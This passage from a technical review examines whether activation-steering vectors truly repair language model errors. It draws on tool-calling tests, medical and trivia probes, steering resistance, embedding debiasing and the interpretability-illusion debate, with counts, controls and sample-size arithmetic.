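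The controls also gained decisions on Phi and Qwen2.5, and the best random direction on Qwen2.5 gained 50. The detectors may explain this, because more than two thirds of the decisions they flagged on Phi were errors, so steering in a random direction had more errors to correct than correct decisions to break. In a separate run on Phi, steering gained 62 decisions with the detectors and lost 32 without them. On Qwen2.5, however, removing the detectors raised the net gain from 79 to 94, because the additional errors that steering corrected outnumbered the additional correct decisions it broke.

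Li and Li then ran stricter tests on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 9B. They preregistered these tests, fixing the vectors, detectors, strengths and pass marks in writing before opening the test questions. They compared each fitted vector with 59 random directions, scoring each by the number of errors it corrected minus the number it turned into other errors. No random direction matched the fitted vector on any of the three models. On Qwen3-8B, the fitted vector scored 27.6% of the targeted errors, and the best random direction scored 2.3%. The p-value was 1/60, or 0.017, for all three models, which is the smallest possible with 59 controls.

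This is good evidence that the direction mattered, but random directions are easy to outperform because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them lie almost at right angles to the fitted vector. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used a harder comparison to test a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. It built 320 control vectors from the same contrast set by swapping the two halves of randomly chosen pairs. The real vector outperformed all 320 random directions, but four of the swapped-pair vectors outperformed it, and it narrowly missed the preregistered standard.

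That failure is hard to interpret because swapping pairs often leaves much of the original direction in place. All four winning vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the real vector. Vectors with swapped pairs may therefore be too similar to the real vector to test it, and random directions may be too weak a control.

The two studies also matched their controls differently. Li and Li gave every direction the same length, and none of their random directions corrected any errors on Gemma 2 9B. Luo and colleagues adjusted each direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount, and one random direction in 20 then had more than half of the real vector's effect. Li and Li's fitted vector may have done better on Gemma 2 9B partly because it disturbed the model more than random directions of the same length.

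Li and Li also tested whether changing activations was necessary by instead adding a constant to the model's output scores on the decisions the detector flagged. On Qwen3-8B, the constant corrected 37 errors, turned 21 into other errors and broke two correct decisions. The steering vector corrected 38, turned 14 into other errors and broke no correct decisions. Neither the difference in corrections nor the difference in replaced errors was statistically significant. On Qwen3-4B, the constant corrected more errors than steering (44 against 37) but also broke more correct decisions (six against one). Yuan and Vlachos had likewise found that a constant could match their vector on reasoning tests. These corrections may be due in large part to the detector.

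### Ten conditions for a claim of repair

The preregistered tests covered one kind of error, calling a tool when the model should have declined. To count as a repair, steering had to meet ten conditions. Four required that there be at least 30 such errors, that steering at zero strength reproduce the original decisions exactly, that the run finish without a fault, and that the fitted vector beat the random ones. Another four required most of the errors that changed to become correct, both as measured and at the low end of the 95% confidence interval. The last two required steering to break at most 5% of all correct decisions, both as measured and at the high end of the interval.

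| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of this kind | 87 | 124 | 96 |
| Became right | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Became a different error | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Stayed the same | 35 | 60 | 69 |
| Share of changed errors that became right | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| Low end of the interval for that share | 60% | 46% | 44% |
| Correct decisions touched | 6 | 50 | 11 |
| Correct decisions broken | 0 | 1 | 1 |
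| Counted as repaired | yes | no | no |

Only Qwen3-8B passed. Over all the test questions, it had a net gain of 40 decisions and Qwen3-4B had a net gain of 39, so accuracy would hardly have distinguished them. The other two models failed because the low end of the interval fell below one half.

Passing these conditions falls well short of a repair in the sense used for code patches. On Qwen3-8B, the vector was an incomplete fix, leaving 49 of the 87 errors it was meant to correct. None of the ten conditions requires a vector to correct a minimum share of the targeted errors, so one that consistently corrected a tenth of them could pass. Li and Li recognise this gap and recommend that later criteria cover it.

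### Why six decisions prove so little

Steering broke no correct decisions on Qwen3-8B, but it touched only six. If each had a 39% chance of breaking, all six would survive with probability $0.61^6$, or about 5%, so this result can't rule out a break rate as high as 39%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, steering would have to touch at least 59 correct decisions and break none, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. It touched fewer than 59 on each of the three models.

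Another of Li and Li's measurements suggests that the vector can do harm. When they removed the detector, the vector broke 29 of the 176 correct tool calls, or 16.5%. If each of the six touched decisions had the same chance of breaking, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of them broke.

The detector limited the possible damage by triggering steering on only six of Qwen3-8B's 211 correct decisions. Even if steering had broken all six, the model would have lost only 2.8% of its correct decisions, which is within the 5% limit. But this protection depends on the mix of questions. A developer whose users ask more questions that trigger the detector by mistake would face a larger, unmeasured risk.

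Sample size also decided the other two verdicts. On Qwen3-4B, 58% of the changed errors became right, and Li and Li needed to show that the true share was above 50%. If the true share is $p$, the number of changed errors needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

Here 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. The formula gives 27 for $p = 0.73$ and 239 for $p = 0.58$. Li and Li's exact calculation gives about 30 and 245. The result is much larger for $p = 0.58$ mostly because the formula divides by the square of the gap between $p$ and 0.5, which is 0.08 for $p = 0.58$ and 0.23 for $p = 0.73$.

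Qwen3-8B had 52 changed errors, more than the number required, while Qwen3-4B had 64, about a quarter of the number required. At Qwen3-4B's rate of changed errors, Li and Li would have needed about 2,100 test questions instead of 548. The verdict on Qwen3-4B therefore means that there was too little evidence, and a larger test could produce either result.

### Limits of the tool-calling results

Li and Li tested small models, and every formal verdict comes from one benchmark. Their second benchmark offers only two actions, so any wrong choice that changes becomes right. The main benchmark's labels came from a language model's rewriting of the questions, and Li and Li did not recheck those labels.

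The researchers used development data to choose which kind of error to test. They dropped another candidate because it reversed the ranking of steering and the constant score shift, so the results may not extend to other errors.

Some of the pass marks are arbitrary, including the requirement that more than half of the changed errors become right. An eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, was not steered because it had 29 correct decisions of the type needed to fit a vector, one short of the minimum of 30. When Li and Li divided the questions differently, the model qualified 57% of the time.

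Scoring four prepared answers makes outcomes easy to count but leaves out much of what happens in use. After steering, a model may rank calling the right tool highest but still write a faulty call. When writing freely, it may also request a detail and guess it in the same reply.

Training may also work better than steering. Ross and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the benchmark from 49% to 70% by training it on 10,500 similar examples of better and worse answers. The model's score on ordinary tool calls barely changed. But they published only totals, so we can't tell how many correct decisions became wrong after training.

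### Corrections and breakages in other tasks

Few steering studies count both the outputs that steering fixes and those it breaks. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Gemma 2 2B as it wrote short Python programs. Their vector fixed 4.0% of the programs that had failed their tests and broke 14.7% of those that had passed. At these rates, steering reduces the number of working programs unless fewer than 22% worked before steering. The tuning probably contributed to the high breakage rate, because Tahimic and Cheng chose the strength that fixed the most programs without counting the ones it broke. They suggest steering only when a detector predicts an error.

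A medical study had better results at one setting. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B to identify patients who needed urgent care. It identified 65 of 144 and missed 79. They computed a vector from the difference between the identified and missed cases. At a strength of 1, the vector corrected five misses and broke five correct detections, while a random direction corrected seven and broke seven. At a strength of 10, the vector corrected 19 misses and broke four correct detections.

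That last result is tentative because Basu and colleagues tested the vector on the cases they had used to compute it. They also ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. The counts of broken decisions leave out harmless cases that steering may have turned into false alarms. The oracle was also a weak proxy, since it searched each reply for set phrases such as advice to call a doctor. A version that recognised more phrasings raised the unsteered model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%. Many of the original misses were therefore detections that the oracle had failed to recognise, and steering may have changed only the wording in some of the corrections.

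Larger models can show the same damage. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters that sometimes write one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct long calculation. They replayed each model's written solution up to the sign and subtracted a direction associated with writing a minus. On one task, this corrected 33 wrong signs in Llama 3.3 70B. It also broke 131 of the 138 correct minus signs but none of the 72 correct plus signs, so subtracting the direction had removed minus signs whether or not they were wrong.

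Agarwal and colleagues found this damage because they also steered solutions that were already correct. A comparison with random directions would not have exposed it. Random directions of the same size changed only one of 923 signs across all five models and both of the study's tasks, so the fitted direction was clearly responsible for its effect.

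## Evidence from inside the model

In the tests in earlier sections, fixes were judged by the model's replies or its top-ranked answer. Researchers have to read the activations and experiment on them to find out whether steering removed the cause of a failure or only overrode it later in the computation.

### Reading a failure and correcting it

The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe. Someone runs a model on many questions, records the activation $h$ at one layer each time, and labels it by whether the answer was wrong. Training then finds a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring

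$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones. The weights form a direction, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. Li and Li's detectors were classifiers of this kind, and they too found many errors that steering then failed to correct.

Using $w$ as a steering vector to push activations from the "wrong" side to the "right" side may have no effect on the model's errors, even if $w$ predicts them. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later layers choose the answer using only the first. The second number is larger for long questions, which the model gets wrong more often. A probe can predict errors from the second number, but changing that number doesn't change any answers.

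Steering along a direction that affects the answer can also work poorly, because right answers may depend on that direction too. Errors may also have little in common. For example, if the right answer is B on one question and D on another, no fixed vector pushes towards both.

### A reasoning failure on medical questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 10,178 questions ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. When at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". The label describes the pattern of results, not a known process in the model. These wrong answers made up 31% of all wrong answers. They look like good candidates for steering because the model can evidently reach the right answer.

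A probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points better than always guessing "other" (66.7%). It recognised 34% of the overthinking cases and 90% of the others. A separate probe distinguished overthinking from right answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 steering settings on up to 1,273 new questions. The settings included mean-difference vectors, the probe's weights, steering at several layers at once, and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably raised accuracy. In the main test, accuracy changed by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4), so a gain of a point or two is possible but a large one is unlikely. Nine settings on a Qwen model changed accuracy by less than a point.

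A bug in the code could also explain the lack of gain, so Liu used the same code to steer refusals. At the best setting, the number of requests refused rose from four to nine out of 50 borderline requests. Seven requests drew more refusals when Liu steered towards refusal than when he steered away from it, and none drew fewer. If steering had no effect, all seven would differ in this direction with probability $0.5^7$, or 0.8%.

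This control shows that the code worked, but it was an easier test under different conditions. The refusal vectors acted at late layers with strengths of 2 to 6, while most of the medical vectors acted at middle layers with strengths of 0.5 to 3. Liu also points out that a refusal depends mainly on the first token, whereas a diagnosis takes sustained reasoning. Three conditions that Liu reran give better evidence that the medical vectors were strong enough, because 38% to 56% of the answers changed. Many of these changes moved the model towards one particular answer letter. With two of the vectors, steering made between 2 and 3.6 right answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected.

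Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs. By his measure, 88% of the overthinking vector lay along the general difference between right and wrong answers, compared with about 0.1% of the refusal vector. Steering the model along that general direction, towards right answers, on every question lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. The model's accuracy therefore depends partly on the overthinking direction, though Liu can't say whether that direction merely overlaps with good reasoning or is part of it.

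Liu did slightly better with a more flexible intervention, a small neural network trained on the same labels to compute a different change for each activation. It corrected 140 answers and broke 104, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The failure can therefore be partly corrected, but a fixed vector appears to be the wrong tool for it.

The probe was more useful for deciding when not to answer. When the model skipped the 40% of test questions it was least likely to get right, according to the probe, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Taking the most common of ten answers gave 72.7% accuracy on all the questions but used ten times as much compute.

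### Hallucinated answers to trivia questions

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to recognise hallucinations, which here meant wrong answers. The best probe for each model rated a random wrong answer as more likely to be a hallucination than a random right one between 58% and 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the five largest models, the probability that the model gave to its own words predicted wrong answers better than the probe did.

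The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers. It was added at one layer and one token, just before the answer began, at three strengths in each direction. Steering corrected 0% of the wrong answers in all 42 combinations of model and strength.

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiments can't separate. The direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or a single push of fixed size, at one layer and one position, may not be enough, and a broader intervention might work. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because Herbster's honesty vector did much worse when steering wasn't applied to the prompt.

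The models may also have lacked the answers. The smallest got only 13% of the questions right. A fixed vector can't contain hundreds of different facts, so it could help only where the answer was already in the model but something blocked its output.

A rate of exactly 0% is suspicious. Roy and colleagues found the same rate when the models chose their words partly at random, which should have made some wrong answers right by luck, even without steering. They report no control like Liu's refusal test, so a fault in the steering code or the scoring could explain the result. Liu's smaller claim, that fixed steering produced no reliable gain, is much better supported.

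Despite these two results, steering can correct false statements, as Herbster's honesty vector did in several settings. One possible reason for the difference is that Herbster's cases all needed much the same change, since the model only had to report what it already knew. Overthinking errors each need a different reasoning step corrected, and trivia errors each need a different fact. If so, a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether steering will work, and it would be more useful to ask whether the same change could correct most of the failures.

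### Models that recover partway through a reply

Steering can also work at first and then stop working. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain how to do 38 ordinary tasks, such as calculating a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to a recognisable topic. The researchers boosted one feature on every token of the reply, at a strength that reduced the average relevance score of first attempts to 30 out of 100.

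In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. It began by describing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A language model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

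Such recoveries were rare. The larger model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1% of steered replies. None of the models restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. These counts miss replies that drifted back to the subject without openly restarting. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the larger model's rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%.

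McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in recovery by comparing prompts paired with their own replies to prompts paired with replies to other prompts. They found 26 features that differed, about half more active in off-topic text and half in on-topic text. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while doing the same to random features raised it slightly, to 4.2%. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most of it remained without them. The researchers don't claim to have found a mechanism for monitoring errors.

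The model may simply be reacting to the off-topic text it has written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic opening of a steered reply, the copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In a matched comparison, it restarted more often than the steered model. So off-topic text can prompt a restart even without steering.

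It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 when they followed an on-topic passage of the same length as the model's correction, and 54.5 when they followed the correction itself. Having relevant text to continue accounts for about half the improvement. The rest might come from internal resistance to steering, or the correction might just be better text to continue from.

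A test of a steering fix may score too little of the reply to catch a later failure. A test that scored only the first sentence of the probability answer would have found that the steering worked perfectly. Lee's tests of disputed answers, like many others, recorded the model's choice without letting it reason first, so they could not detect a return to the old behaviour later in a reply. The size of this risk is unknown. McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards nonsense, whereas a model should be less likely to restart a reply that steering has improved. Herbster's honesty vector held up over five turns of questioning. Still, scoring whole replies is an easy precaution, especially for larger models and where a prompt tells the model to check its work.

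### A measure of bias that was also the target

Before activation steering existed, researchers had argued about whether a fix reaches the cause of a failure. An early case concerned word embeddings, which give each word a single list of numbers for other programs to use. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far it lay along the direction from "she" to "he". They removed that direction from every word that isn't inherently about gender, which reduced the bias to zero by their measure.

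Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender bias in word embeddings remained after debiasing. They took the 5,000 words that had been most biased, trained a classifier on the debiased embeddings of 1,000 of them, and used it to predict whether each of the others had leaned male or female. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. For another method, which tried to confine gender to a single number in each word's embedding during training, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.5%.

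This happened because removing one direction hardly changes words' positions relative to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's bias but doesn't determine it. The fix therefore worked directly on a weak proxy for bias.

The objection to probes also applies here, since a classifier may recover bias that no other program would use. Gonen and Goldberg argue that a program for sorting job applications could learn to favour men from such clues, but they didn't test one. The objection is weaker for embeddings than for a chat model, because embeddings are made for training other programs, any of which could pick up the remaining bias.

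### An intervention that opens a new route

Researchers later disputed whether changing a model's behaviour shows how the model normally works. They often copy part of an activation from one run into another. If copying the part along some direction changes the answer as expected, they conclude that the model stores the relevant information there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this conclusion can be wrong, and built a tiny network to show how.

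The network turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. Because the second number is always zero, the output equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third number. The first number has no effect. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying only the part along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first changes the activation to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, just as if the input had changed to 5. But the copying leaves the third number unchanged. It uses the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to make the second number nonzero. Makelov and colleagues call this normally unused route a dormant pathway.

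They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, which can work out that if Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, Mary receives it. Their search found a direction inside one block of the model that earlier work had judged unimportant for this task. Copying only the part of the block's activation along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name on average, but copying the whole activation slightly strengthened that preference. When they took out the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the effect shrank to 13.5%. The direction had passed a held-out test, because the test sentences used names and templates not used in the search.

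Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction that includes some of this variation may still describe the model faithfully. They also applied the removal test to the tiny network's third number, which both sides agree carries the information. Copying along what remained of that direction gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction failed a test it should have passed.

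That counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the direction shorter after the removal than it was before. When the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for copying assumes, it gives the full output of 5. But so does the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory. The network is too simple for the removal test to tell the two apart, so it doesn't settle the argument.

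Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often share a task, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself. In another experiment, they fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction overfits and would probably fail on any other fact.

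Steering is somewhat less exposed to this problem than the experiments in dispute. Most steering vectors act on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because everything passed on from earlier layers goes through it. In the residual stream, a direction for the name task changed 74.8% of answers, and still changed 63.1% after a similar removal. But steering adds a vector of any chosen length instead of copying a value from a real run, so it can still produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. A successful steering vector is therefore weak evidence about why the model failed.

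### Whether a repair has to reach the cause

A steering fix can still be a repair even if it reaches the right answer by an unusual route and leaves the weights unchanged. Makelov and colleagues reason similarly about editing facts. They see nothing wrong with using a dormant pathway to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, because the person editing the model means to change it. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

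Defining a repair by the model's behaviour is correct, because an engineer who could test every input would learn nothing more about whether the fix was a repair by looking inside the model. Rejecting good behavioural results because of a probe would also be a mistake, since the probe may detect a leftover signal that doesn't affect the model's output.

But she can test only a few inputs, and internal evidence can help her choose them. Weyuker argued that two programs with identical outputs may still need different tests, and the same is true of models. Suppose one model no longer leans towards the user's wrong answer, while another still does until steering pulls it back at a late layer. Both could give the same replies to all 50 tuning prompts, but they are likely to fail on different prompts.

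Suppose the engineer's vector acts at layer 25. For each disputed question, she can measure how far the user's wrong answer leads the right one at layer 24. If the lead is between 1 and 4 on her 50 tuning prompts, and the vector shifts the balance toward the right answer by about 5, all 50 prompts will pass. She can then look for objections that raise the lead above 5, perhaps by repeating the claim or citing a false authority, and run the steered model on those. If it switches to the user's answer, she has found an incomplete fix that a random sample of new prompts might have missed. If it keeps the right answer, the lead at layer 24 was a poor guide to where the fix would fail.
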